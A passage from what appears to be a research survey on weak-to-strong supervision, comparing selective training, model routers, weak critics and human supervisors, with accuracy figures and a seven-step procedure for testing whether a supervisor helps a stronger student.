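*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* instead uses a classifier to estimate whether the student can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer, and otherwise on an adjusted version of the supervisor's label. A 14-billion-parameter student with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor reached 90.6% accuracy on science questions, compared with 88.1% when trained on every weak label and 93.4% when trained on correct labels.

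The classifier was trained on a different set of science questions and had an AUROC of 0.89 on this one. Its AUROC was about 0.8 on reading comprehension, 0.64 on a harder test of common sense, and 0.48 on school mathematics problems, slightly worse than guessing. Even when trained on the mathematics problems themselves, it reached only 0.69. A developer who tested it only on science questions would not have known that it fails on mathematics.

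### Why routers miss most of the available gain

A router also has to predict which model will be right, usually from the question alone. Lu and colleagues compared 21 routers, and even the best scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle accuracy, depending on the question set. The five best methods differed by only about 0.2 points on average, and one of them simply looks up which models did well on similar questions.

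These routers mostly learn which models are good overall. In one collection with nine models, 14% of the questions had correct answers from at most three models, and those questions accounted for 65% of the gap to the oracle. The routers kept choosing the generally strong models on those questions, although the correct answers were spread more evenly across the pool. Two routers could choose different models on up to 70% of questions and still have nearly the same accuracy, because each was right when the other was wrong about equally often.

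Lu and colleagues increased the training questions from 23,000 to 302,000, used a larger network to process them and trained the whole router, but accuracy rose by only 1.2 points on average, leaving a gap of 13.3 points. Chen tried four routers on 15 models, and the best achieved 9% of the oracle gain, with an interval that included zero. Another router, GPT-5-mini, was given each question with a description of every model's strengths, and it always chose the model that was best overall.

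A selection rule for distillation has an advantage over these routers because it can use both models' outputs. Lu and colleagues likewise suggest letting a router see part of each model's attempt. Seeing the outputs would not remove the part of the gap that comes from luck.

### Using the weak model as a critic

A weak supervisor can also comment on the student's answer and leave the student to decide what to change. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The critic does not need the correct answer, because pointing out a missing condition or an unchecked case may be enough.

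| Test | Strong model | Weak critic | Strong model alone | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The AIME gain is two problems out of 60. The IFEval gain is large, but much of it may come from the strong model having a second try. Jin and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was right. On IFEval, this was 77.8% for the strong model alone and 90.8% with critiques. It was still 88.0% when they reused, wherever available, critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, the three figures were 83.8%, 90.4% and 83.3%, so the content of the critique mattered more there. Having the strong model revise without a critique,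 or criticise itself, would show how much the weak model adds.

They then trained the strong model to do without the critic, using on-policy distillation from a copy of itself that sees the critique. Accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best point in training, then fell to 39.3% by the end. These best scores are somewhat inflated because they used the same questions to choose the best point and to measure it. Training on science used only 129 questions.

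The training method also needs an answer key, because it keeps a critique only if the critique is relevant and the revised answer is correct. A critique can pass this filter even when the original answer was already right, so passing does not prove that the critique helped.

Revising with a critic doesn't require an answer key, but the break-even condition still applies, with corrected answers replacing positive flips and spoiled answers replacing negative flips. The forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* advises first checking that the critic is better at the task than the judge. A weak critic usually fails this check, so the developer should count how many wrong answers its critiques correct and how many right answers they spoil.

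### Human supervisors

People may have knowledge that a model lacks, such as local customs or what a user really wanted. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people with Anthropic's Sonnet model on 3,957 questions that resemble oversight work, including checking facts, spotting deception and judging whether an agent's plan is safe. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer of three people on each question. These answers were right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet's were right 65.3% of the time. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%.

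With these rates, following people helps if the selection rule picks positive flips at 1.2 times the rate of negative ones, a much lower ratio than most weak models require. Under the earlier table's assumptions, a score that separates the two kinds of flip with an AUROC of 0.7 could add almost 3 points. People's errors were also less correlated with a model's (0.41) than the errors of two models, Sonnet and Google's Gemini, were with each other (0.60).

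The 12.7% is probably higher than it would be on ordinary tasks, because Shi and colleagues chose questions on which models do poorly. It also includes luck, since the committees were right on 37% of Sonnet's errors, and a coin toss would be right on half of its errors on two-option questions.

The advantage proved hard to use in practice. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and human-AI pairing. Even when they used the test questions to choose the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Either the signals separated the flips poorly, or thresholds fitted on some tasks failed on others.

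AI assistance made people's errors more like the model's. When people chose from three answers suggested by Sonnet, their accuracy on questions Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for people without help. On questions Sonnet got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher than that of people without help. Overall accuracy barely changed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from fact-checking at Google DeepMind. Choosing between human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than relying on either alone. Showing people the AI's verdict and explanation made them rely on it too much, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

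All these results concern combining answers. For training, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that models trained on their own labels did better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels, especially on tasks where the models far outperform people. An assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 and trained without human labels matched, on average, one trained with high-quality human labels. The assistant trained without human labels was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and coding. None of these studies trained a stronger model on people's answers only where people seemed more reliable and then counted the flips, so there is no direct evidence that doing this transfers human knowledge.

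Human errors may also be harder to filter out than a small model's. Several theories of weak-to-strong gains assume that the student cannot easily represent the supervisor's mistakes. But if people consistently prefer long or confident answers, a large model can learn that preference from very little data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a student can pick up a misaligned supervisor's behaviour in the same way, although its experiments do not include harmful human labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that most earlier work assumes clean data, while in practice both the supervisor and the unlabelled inputs often have systematic biases.

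### A procedure

1. **Build a checkable subset.** Use questions that experts can settle with enough time, or whose answers will become known later. To test a selection rule, label only the inputs on which the two models disagree, because the others cannot be flips.
2. **Calibrate on the easier part and test on the harder part.** The questions that nobody can check are probably harder than those in the subset. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that a student can end up worse than its supervisor when the test data differ from the training data.
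3. **Check the break-even condition.** Count the flips of each kind that the rule sends to the supervisor. With the ImageNet shares, 1,000 images would be enough for a clear result with ViT-S and ViT-T. For the pair with 80% and 60% accuracy, it would take about 4,500 inputs to show that the rule does harm.
4. **Run a small pilot on a copy of the student.** As with partitioning, compare it with a random selection of the same size, and also with a run that has no supervisor.
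5. **Count the answers gained and lost.** Compare the original and new students on fresh checkable inputs, and label those where their answers differ. No other input can affect the transfer gain.
6. **Look for inherited errors.** On inputs the supervisor gets wrong, measure how often each student gives the same wrong answer. Repeat this for groups of inputs that share a likely bias, such as long answers or one topic, because an average can hide a large rise in a small group.
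7. **Keep the original student as the fallback.** Use it if the gain is within the margin of error or the inherited errors have increased, and also for kinds of input that the checkable subset does not cover. The supervisor can still act as a critic if its comments correct more answers than they spoil.
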